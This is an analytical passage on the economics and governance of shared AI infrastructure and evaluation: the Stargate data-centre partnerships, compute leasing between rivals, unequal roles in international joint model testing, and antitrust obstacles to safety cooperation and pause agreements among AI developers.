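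Goto blamed the delay on slow site selection and the number of parties involved. He said SoftBank and OpenAI each had their own list of sites and had to agree on priorities. The choice of sites may also have affected who controlled them, because each partner would probably have had a stronger claim to a site it had found itself.

In September 2025 the three companies named five more sites and said they were on course to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of the year (SoftBank, 2025). The Information reported the following February that they had missed this goal, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. Three people involved in the project said that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres, and that the partners had argued over their responsibilities and the venture's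 structure. All three companies declined to comment.

The claim that Stargate had no staff rests on unnamed sources, but Catz and Goto said publicly that the venture had not yet taken shape and that the partners hadn't agreed on what belonged to it. So the dispute over structure is well established, but it is less certain how much of it was about control.

### From a joint company to separate leases

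OpenAI also tried to build its own sites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which also draws on The Information, says OpenAI staff searched the country for sites that could each support 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate entity that would build data centres and lease them to OpenAI. But lenders wanted much more from OpenAI than from an established company such as Oracle, so it was cheaper for Oracle to sign the leases.

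Oracle and OpenAI reportedly share any cost overruns and savings in their 4.5-gigawatt deal. This is a sensible protection against hold-up, because if Oracle alone paid for overruns, OpenAI could keep demanding expensive changes at no cost to itself.

OpenAI and SoftBank disagreed over who would control a site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI hoped the site would be its first self-built data centre, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's team reportedly flew to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son.

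OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 9 January. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would build and operate the site, and OpenAI would lease 1.2 gigawatts there. OpenAI and SoftBank would each invest $500 million in SB Energy, and the partners would use OpenAI's data-centre design. The Information's sources say that SB Energy will own the project and that OpenAI controls the layout of the chips, cooling, racks and power equipment.

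The Milam County deal is close to what Grossman and Hart would recommend, with a single owner and explicit rights for the partner that knows most about design. Fear of hold-up may have shaped the deal, but OpenAI's trouble with lenders could have led to the same arrangement.

Another negotiation failed in March 2026, when the partners in the data centre campus at Abilene, Texas, dropped an expansion. Some headlines wrongly suggested that they had cancelled the whole data centre. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms* relays a Bloomberg report that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe had been discussing an increase from about 1.2 to 2 gigawatts since mid-2025. The talks broke down over financing and because OpenAI kept changing its forecast of how much capacity it would need. Winter weather had also damaged part of the cooling system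 and taken several buildings offline for days, which strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe.

Crusoe didn't suffer much hold-up because other companies wanted the space. Nvidia reportedly gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and tried to bring in Meta so that the site would use Nvidia's chips rather than AMD's. Microsoft eventually took the capacity, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A person close to Crusoe considered Microsoft the more reliable tenant.

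In late April 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the Stargate joint venture after the partners spent months arguing over who would have ultimate control, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. By then, OpenAI was calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

Some partners outside the original group were also unhappy. OpenAI put a British project on hold and blamed regulation and energy costs, but Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the only thing that had changed was OpenAI's financing environment. In Narvik, Norway, the British company Nscale had developed a site expecting to rent capacity to OpenAI, but Microsoft took over the lease. A person familiar with Microsoft's decision said some partners felt "let down and misled". Companies that invest first often make this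 complaint, but in Narvik, as in Abilene, a second tenant limited the damage.

### Whether Stargate failed

OpenAI says that it is ahead of its original schedule. It claims to have secured more than 8 gigawatts and plans to invest over $600 billion by the end of the decade, according to Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026). Construction has certainly continued, and by late 2026 several sites carried the Stargate name or belonged to the same partnerships:

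- Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, although Oracle hasn't confirmed this, as Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports.
- Vantage Data Centers is building a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. The state approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for it in November, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.
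- A New Mexico site was under construction in September. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.
- OpenAI has leased a campus in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years. The headlines gave its size as 10 gigawatts, but that is the planned power supply, and OpenAI (2026) puts the computing capacity at about 8.

Oracle said on 20 November that it had raised all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). It had raised about $20 billion that month from new shares and from bonds paying 7% to 8.65%.

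The Ohio deal also shows how a third party can remove the threat of hold-up. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, while Nvidia provides credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts (SB Energy, 2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant. If SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly make up any loss of value, up to $105 billion.

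In the earlier example, a guarantee of 60 would raise o from 10 to 60. After renegotiation, the builder would get (100 + 60)/2 = 80, the full rent it was promised, so it could afford to build. Nvidia takes on the risk in return for gaining a chip customer.

Those who consider Stargate a success can fairly say that OpenAI needed data centres rather than a joint company, and that it is getting them. The first two Abilene buildings were running 12 months after vertical construction began, and Cleanview has recorded no faster start. But Crusoe began that construction in September 2024, four months before Stargate was announced, so the joint venture can't be credited with the fast start. Much of the capacity that OpenAI has secured also doesn't exist yet. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio are due in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032.

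The joint company did stall, because two-party deals replaced the group agreement. The wider building programme is harder to judge, since the partners gave themselves until January 2029 to invest the $500 billion. While it waited, OpenAI turned to Amazon, Google, AMD and Cerebras for computing power. This may have cost it more than a working joint venture would have, but outsiders can't easily tell.

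OpenAI's weak credit and the dispute over control both contributed to the stall. With better credit, OpenAI could have built and owned its sites without sharing decisions, but it needed other companies' money and so had to bargain over control. The two-party deals moved faster partly because each covered one site or one block of capacity and involved fewer owners. OpenAI could accept SoftBank's ownership in Milam County without settling what Oracle would own elsewhere.

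### Nvidia and its partners' customers

A company can also seek control over computing capacity that it doesn't own. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced its AI Compute Partnership, which helps smaller cloud companies borrow money to build data centres. Nvidia guarantees each facility a minimum revenue, usually for six years, and pays the difference if customers spend less. If they spend more, Nvidia takes a share of the excess, on top of what it earned from selling the chips. Nvidia hasn't disclosed the percentages, but by 26 July it had committed $36 billion.

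The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Nvidia had told some of these cloud companies they could rent out its chips only to customers Nvidia approved. Nvidia also reportedly wanted the companies to spread capacity among several smaller AI developers instead of giving most of it to one large customer. Some of the cloud companies objected that they should choose their own customers. The Journal said Nvidia then paused some deals, partly because of the objections and partly because its own staff worried about antitrust scrutiny. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* summarises the report.

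Nvidia denied the pause. A spokesperson said the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". The statement doesn't address whether Nvidia had asked to approve customers.

If the report is right, the two sides were arguing over who could choose the tenants. That right normally belongs to the cloud companies, which own the chips and can rent them to anyone unless they agree otherwise in a contract. Nvidia has a legitimate interest in who the tenants are because it must pay if they don't. But that doesn't fully explain why it would prefer several small customers, since one large, creditworthy tenant would often be safer. Nvidia may also want to keep any single AI company from becoming powerful enough to negotiate lower prices. A compute pool with an outside guarantor could face the same dispute if the guarantor asks for a say in which members get chip-hours.

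### Renting from a rival

Anthropic's lease with SpaceX shows that competitors can share computing capacity without owning it jointly. SpaceX now includes Elon Musk's AI business, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, which takes the figure from the news site Teslarati. By November Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month in total, according to a New York Times report cited in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026). Anthropic may have rented more capacity by then, but neither account explains the difference. Google, another competitor, pays SpaceX between $800 million and $920 million a month, depending on the source.

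These deals are simpler than a joint venture because the parties only need to agree on a price, an amount of capacity and some dates. SpaceX had already chosen the site and installed the chips, so Anthropic didn't have to argue with a competitor about either. Hold-up is also less of a danger, since Anthropic can run its models on other companies' chips and SpaceX can rent Colossus to other tenants. Either party to Google's lease can reportedly end it on 90 days' notice after an initial period, so neither depends on the other for long.

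Renting compute instead of building it seems to be expensive. Colossus 1's roughly 300 megawatts would cost an owner between $2.1 billion and $3.9 billion a year, including the chips, based on Epoch AI's estimates for a typical data centre. Anthropic reportedly pays $15 billion a year, roughly four to seven times as much. The comparison is crude, because Colossus 1 isn't a typical data centre and the rent figure comes from a second-hand report. But it suggests that companies able to build together would save a lot of money, and that Anthropic was willing to pay a large premium for machines that were already running.

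Leases can therefore replace pooling for companies that have plenty of money and need compute quickly, as long as somebody has capacity to spare. SpaceX has spare capacity partly because its own AI products have disappointed. Musk has told his technical staff to focus more on revenue per chip than on benchmark results, and he has complained that SpaceX's models are falling behind. If they catch up, SpaceX may want its chips back when the leases end, or sooner if the contracts allow it. University researchers and small developers can't afford rents like these.

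## Unequal authority in joint AI evaluation

A testing body that can't pay for its own computing can still join a shared evaluation by supplying translators, test questions or local knowledge. Some scholars think such partnerships are weaker than they look because members who do the work but have no say in decisions learn only their own part of it. When a project ends, these members are hardly better able to test a model by themselves, so they have little reason to join the next one. If enough of them stay away, the group loses the languages and expertise it needed them for, even without a broken promise or a dispute over facilities.

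### How to judge an evaluator's position

Adan and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They judge an evaluator's position by its power, access and independence, and by whether it has enough resources.

Power over a joint evaluation can be divided into design authority, which is the power to decide what the evaluation tests and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the compute, model access, data and money it runs on. Design authority can be divided further, because an institute can write hundreds of test questions without any say in what counts as a pass. Setting such rules is framework authority, and writing questions under someone else's rules is content authority.

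Access covers who may apply, how long access lasts, and whether evaluators can query the model themselves or only study answers that someone else collected. Resources are adequate if they allow rigorous testing that suits the place where people will use the model. Kenyan researchers, for instance, criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, for neglecting tropical diseases. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, publish what they find and repeat the test later without anyone's approval. Adan and colleagues record credit separately, since co-authoring one report doesn't enable an institute to run the next test.

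The two kinds of power combine in four ways.

| | Controls the infrastructure | Doesn't control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Decides the design | Constrained independence: the evaluator needs nobody's approval but is short of money or staff | Dependent innovation: the evaluator designs a test that it can't run or repeat without help |
| Doesn't decide the design | Execution without design: the evaluator runs tests that others wrote | Extractive collaboration: the evaluator supplies data or labour |

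### What twelve African projects controlled

Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations of AI in African languages and settings between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers rated every project separately and then settled their disagreements.

They classed four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Only two reached a high level of independence: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, a South African collection of tweets for testing whether models can recognise sentiment. Both teams controlled their own design and infrastructure.

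The Uhura benchmark is a more typical case. Masakhane, an African research community, designed it by translating two English tests into six African languages. OpenAI gave the team free credits to test its models, and several team members worked for OpenAI. The team published without restriction, but it could see only the models' answers, and OpenAI could have ended the team's access.

Lack of money explains less of this inequality than one might expect. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips, and the SAfriSenti team used university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. A University of Barcelona group used a single ordinary graphics card to test its ultrasound software on images from hospitals in five African countries. Ten African co-authors received credit for collecting the images, but the paper records no African role in the design or analysis.

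Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly create the link between infrastructure and independence, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They think the cases add one finding, that design authority alone never raised independence above "partial". But their scale defines "partial" as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that others can withdraw, so a team with only design authority could hardly have scored higher. They also count a grant as the evaluator's own money, since a funder can't usually take it back midway. If they had treated grants like company credits, Sunbird would probably have lost its high rating.

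The evidence on short-term access is stronger because it comes from the providers' published terms. None of the access programmes the projects used renews automatically, so researchers must reapply for each project or block of credit. None of the commercial programmes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources for data, computing and model access. If a team needs all five and each independently has an 80% chance of renewal, it has a 33% chance of keeping them all.

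Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass it. The problem extends beyond Africa. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between AI companies and outside evaluators in general.

### Who did what in three joint tests

Adan and colleagues studied the International Network, whose members are mostly rich, to find out whether the pattern reflects African poverty or the way institutions share evaluation. They recorded what each of the ten members did in each of the three joint tests published so far, which gave 29 records because the United States took no part in the third.

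| Member | First test, November 2024 | Second test, February 2025 | Third test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Commented | Absent |
| Japan | No record | Led and ran models | Translated and graded |
| Australia | No record | Ran models | Added metrics and ran models |
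| France | No record | Added a benchmark | Added tasks and ran models |
| South Korea | No record | Translated and graded | Added variations and ran models |
| EU AI Office | No record | Commented | Ran models |
| Canada | No record | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
| Kenya | No record | Graded | Added tasks, translated and graded |

Every institute that led a test also ran models in it. For the other members, 14 records describe a role, and only five of those roles include running models. The remaining seven records are blank because the report on the first test names only its three leaders, so all the information about members that didn't lead comes from two tests.

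Kenya's role in the tests grew. In the second test, its staff graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. These tasks made up about 6% of the total in each language, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the four members that helped design the third test without leading it, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

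Canada, a much richer country, was in nearly the same position. Its staff translated, graded and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the hacking tests, but there is no record of them running a model in any of the three. By contrast, the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues found no sign that it helped design them.

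Published documents differ on who led the third test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader alongside Singapore and the UK, but another page from the department names only Singapore and the UK. If Japan was a leader, it is an exception to the rule that leaders always ran models, since there is no record of it running any.

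Ordinary members also had more influence than the table suggests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore kept the judge models' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet in the third test because of feedback on the second. France wrote its own instructions for a judge model, and members argued over what should count as safe.

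Singapore shared the tools. The organisers put the second test's questions and metrics on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The two models in that test were also open, so Kenya could have repeated it without asking anyone, if it had the staff and machines. The third test would not have needed much computing either. Its Kiswahili part took 312 runs, with 156 tasks run on each of two models.

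Adan and colleagues worked only from documents, so they can't tell whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had to accept them. A report may also describe its leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. UK AISI says that members split up the analysis of the hacking tests "for proper division of resources", which is an ordinary reason to specialise. It makes sense for Kiswahili speakers to grade Kiswahili, but less so for them to do it twice without learning to run the test, if one aim is to build capacity in every member.

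### Where automated scoring failed

The judge models in the third test disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Across all languages, disagreement rates ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. No Indian institute belongs to the Network, and Kenya didn't control the scoring. Adan and colleagues point out that the tools worked worst in the languages of people with the least authority over them, but don't claim one caused the other.

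Limited language support is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. According to Seah and colleagues, the developer of the less reliable judge says the model supports only English. The second test also provides evidence against authority as the cause. Japan co-led that test and ran part of it independently, yet the judge disagreed with human graders most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%.

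Unequal authority could make evaluation errors harder to fix. A Kenyan grader is more likely than a Singaporean engineer to notice that a judge has misread a Kiswahili answer. If the grader can only comment, the correction depends on whether the lead institute has time to act on it.

### Leaders may be the ones doing too much

An older theory suggests that the leaders have more reason to complain. In the 1960s, many Americans thought their NATO allies were leaving them with too much of the cost of defence. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argued that this would happen even if every ally simply followed its own interests.

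Suppose a large and a small institute both benefit from any test that either runs. Each test costs 10. The small institute values every test half as much as the large one does, and each extra test is worth less than the last.

| Test | Worth to the large institute | Worth to the small institute | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | Large |
| Second | 28 | 14 | Large |
| Third | 16 | 8 | Large |
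| Fourth | 8 | 4 | Nobody |

On its own, the small institute would run two tests. But once the large institute has run three, a fourth would cost 10 and be worth only 4 to the small institute, so it runs none. The large institute pays all the costs and gets two-thirds of the benefits. The two also run too few tests, because the fourth would be worth 12 to them together, more than it would cost.

Olson and Zeckhauser use "larger" to mean the member that values the shared benefit more, which is usually but not always the richer one. They tested the theory against the defence budgets of 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of an economy and the share it spent was a moderate 0.49. Portugal was small but spent 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser use it to illustrate that forces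 can serve a purely national purpose, since it could send troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola. Such private benefits give a country a reason to pay even when its allies would cover the shared ones.

Zeckhauser later cited Saudi Arabia, which had to cut its output by more than its share whenever the oil cartel OPEC wanted to keep prices up. But Kwon's *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action* (1998) found that by the 1970s economic size no longer predicted contributions to international organisations.

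Size doesn't predict much about contributions in the Network either. Singapore has one of its smaller economies and led all three tests, while the United States has the largest and dropped out. Without separate evidence of what Singapore values, saying that it must value joint testing more only restates that it contributes more. The work was also spread more widely than the theory would suggest. Adan and colleagues estimate that Singapore and the UK supplied 23 of the third report's 70 authors, and that Australia, which didn't lead, supplied the most of any member. But author counts don't measure hours worked or the cost of computing, and Singapore wrote the grading guides, ran the main tests on leaks and fraud, and led the analysis.

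A leader can do more than its share of the work and still have too much control. Olson and Zeckhauser noted in a footnote that some allies may supply extra forces in return for influence, while others concede on policy so that someone else will pay more. The members who get their way then value the alliance more and contribute more, while the rest contribute even less. In joint testing, an institute that does most of the work will naturally pick the tests it cares about, which gives the others less reason to share the work next time.

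Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead testing for at least one type of harm or group of tasks, have direct access to the models, and be free to reuse the tests afterwards. The current leaders would give up little by granting access and reuse. Leadership is harder to share, because if a small institute couldn't find the staff for it, the current leaders would have to do the work while the small institute made the decisions.

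### The American absence

The United States began as one of the Network's leaders, but its role shrank quickly. NIST announced in November 2024 that the US AI Safety Institute would be the Network's first chair, and the institute ran the 14-language part of the first joint test. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) then reported that the Americans would attend the February summit without the institute's technical staff. The Network published its second test on the day the summit opened. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) doesn't list the United States among that test's participants, and Adan and colleagues found only a reference to American comments on the hacking analysis.

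By the third test, in July 2025, the United States had stopped taking part, although it attended the Vancouver meeting where the Network published the results. The participants don't explain why in their accounts of the test. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the head of South Korea's institute said members had agreed to keep working together despite diverging national approaches. The timing fits a change of priorities under the Trump administration, but a staff shortage could have had the same effect.

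Neither theory about unequal roles explains the absence well. The United States had plenty of authority, so it didn't leave for lack of influence. It had led only one test, so it probably didn't leave from exhaustion either. If the new administration simply valued joint testing less, Olson and Zeckhauser's theory does explain the absence, because the United States could still read the published results without paying for them.

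### Whether unequal roles lead to a stall

UK AISI still listed all ten members in July 2026, including Kenya and Canada. If unequal roles drove members away, those with the least authority should have left first. Kenya isn't on the Australian department's list of attendees at the Vancouver meeting, but missing one meeting is weak evidence that it is losing interest, especially since its staff had just taken on more work.

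In theory, though, a small institute can have an incentive to leave. Suppose the published results are worth 42 to it whether or not it takes part, and taking part uses staff time worth 6. If its staff can get the tests changed so that the results are worth 52, it should take part. If the leader ignores them, the institute gains only experience and credit, which may not be worth 6.

Governments and users may also stop trusting results that a few countries control. The scoring errors in Kiswahili and Hindi would give them a reason, but neither Adan and colleagues nor the joint reports describe anyone rejecting a result because of them. Members can also delay changes they dislike. In July 2025, according to Yoo, some members blocked a proposal to rename the Network, after the American and British institutes had changed their own names. The Network changed its name anyway that December.

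The evidence is better on funding that runs out. All twelve African projects used temporary resources, and none combined a permanent team, its own computing and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but, as far as the public record shows, lacks its own computing. A benchmark that nobody can afford to rerun on new models soon goes out of date. Adan and colleagues describe deadlines and the need to reapply, but they don't name a project that stopped when its credits expired.

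The Network's dependence on a single leader has been partly tested. After losing the United States as an active tester, it completed its largest joint test so far, which suggests that two committed leaders were enough. Losing Singapore might do more damage, because its staff ran the main multilingual tests in both later exercises. Other members could use the Moonshot toolkit, but they would have to learn how to organise a test across nine or ten languages.

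The Network published three joint tests in the nine months to July 2025, and Adan and colleagues had found no fourth by October 2026. The gap may have come from fatigue among the leaders, but members also spent part of that time writing the best-practice guide, which could explain it too.

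## Antitrust law, secrecy and self-interest among rival developers

The International Network's members can exchange test questions and results without losing customers to one another. But AI developers compete for customers, staff and chips, and industry observers disagree about why developers share so little.

Developers and some lawyers say companies would do more joint safety work if they weren't afraid of antitrust suits and of exposing their secrets. Sceptics reply that the law already allows nearly all of this work, and that joint bodies serve mainly to prevent stricter regulation or to raise smaller rivals' costs. The disagreement matters because loosening antitrust law would help developers who are held back only by these fears, but it would also help any who want to form a cartel.

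### What antitrust law treats as risky

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group.

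Developers could make any of these agreements with good intentions. Two companies might set a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford more testing. They might agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. They might also agree to hold back a dangerous model.

The table draws on Felstead's analysis and on a legal commentary published by Mondaq.

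| What competitors do together | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share attack methods, model vulnerabilities and incident reports | Low | Technical facts reveal little about prices or plans |
| Test each other's models or design tests together | Usually low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
| Write safety standards | Depends on the rules | Members could use a standard to shut out rivals |
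| Exchange release dates, prices or investment plans | High | Companies can use them to collude without an explicit deal |
| Agree to delay releases, cap capabilities or pause | Highest | A court may see a restriction of output |

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If the developers sign a contract with each other, a court might condemn it per se. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. A pause required by law would not raise the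 antitrust problem.

Felstead (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026) points out that an effective pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, all of which help to prove that an agreement exists. The monitoring that would keep six developers compliant in a repeated game would therefore also produce evidence for anyone suing them.

Good intentions may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that.

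### What the law already allows

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. According to Mondaq, their policy statement covered technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not companies' prices, output, costs or strategic plans. In 2015 Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

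AI companies have much less reassurance under antitrust law when they discuss how fast to develop their next models than when they warn each other about a new way to bypass their models' safeguards.

Another statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, helps competitors that contract to do research together. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. American chipmakers used the Act's 1984 forerunner when they set up the research consortium SEMATECH. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on test methods. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint pause.

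In autumn 2026, current and former antitrust officials were sceptical about going further. Mondaq collects statements from four of them:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from competition.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.
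- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under President Biden, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, said companies needed no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Officials from two administrations that disagreed on much else gave much the same answer, which is good evidence that ordinary joint testing is legal. Miller, writing from a law firm's point of view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the public debate suggests. The most common answer from a panel of antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name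 the respondents or say how many gave each answer.

Developers currently have little antitrust guidance on working with competitors. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on such collaboration, which dated from 2000. The guidelines had offered a "safety zone" to partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and to research ventures with at least three independent rivals. The largest AI developers might not have qualified. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the Justice Department is reportedly considering guidelines for AI safety.

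Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how it would probably respond to a specific plan. This is an inexpensive way to check the legal risk of a joint test, so developers who decline to use it can't blame legal uncertainty alone for a stalled agreement. The letter wouldn't protect them completely, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and officials change. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that President Trump had nominated a new head of the Antitrust Division, Adam Candeub.

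### Amodei's waiver and the lawsuit that followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Miller describes the waiver as permission for rival developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. So the waiver would cover few topics, but they would include the one with the greatest legal risk. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

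OpenAI took a different view of the law. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than a slowdown. Lehane's statement is strong evidence against the idea that antitrust law prevents all cooperation between developers.

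Three days later, four consumers sued. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and want triple damages and an injunction. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

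The suit may well fail, since executives can agree with an essay in public without agreeing to do anything. But even a weak case is expensive to defend. Suppose a joint test is worth b to a company. There is a chance q that someone sues, legal fees would be K, and the plaintiffs would win actual damages of D, tripled, with probability w. The company should take part only if

b > q(K + 3wD).

A test might be worth 100 to the public but only 10 to the company. Assume the company has a 50% chance of being sued, and that a suit would mean fees of 20 and a 5% chance of having to pay damages of 200, tripled to 600. The expected legal cost is then 25, so the company stays out. If it qualifies for single damages, the cost falls to 15, which is still more than the test is worth to it. Official guidance that reduced the chance of a suit to 10% would cut the cost to 5, even with triple damages, and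 the company would take part. But private plaintiffs can ignore the guidance, so the chance might not fall that far.

Companies can reasonably fear litigation even when the planned work is legal. This fear is a much better explanation for why a company avoids tests that mostly benefit others than for why it holds back from work it badly wants to do for its own benefit.

Congress could remove part of the antitrust risk. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg reported in September that the exemption had been added to the annual defence bill. Because it applies to sharing information, it would not cover an agreement among companies to limit AI development.

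By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were asking for such limits too. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that developers commit not to cross certain thresholds until they can better understand and monitor their models. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* explains that he would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If rival companies agreed to this by themselves, the per se rule would apply.

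On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay that relied more on legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, says that he suggested mandatory audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Such a law would solve the enforcement problem and also the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

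### What rivals could learn from a test

An antitrust waiver would protect a company from lawsuits but not from a competitor that learns its secrets. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists problems besides antitrust that partners would have to manage, including trade secrets, intellectual property and the division of liability.

The most useful safety tests also reveal the most about a model. A developer that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what it does well and can guess when it will go on sale. Felstead notes that access to such a model could reveal market-sensitive information even if nobody hands over a document. Because the same test creates both a commercial loss and an antitrust risk, outsiders can't easily tell which one worries a reluctant company. If Congress granted an antitrust waiver and developers still kept their unreleased models from each other, secrecy would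 be the better explanation.

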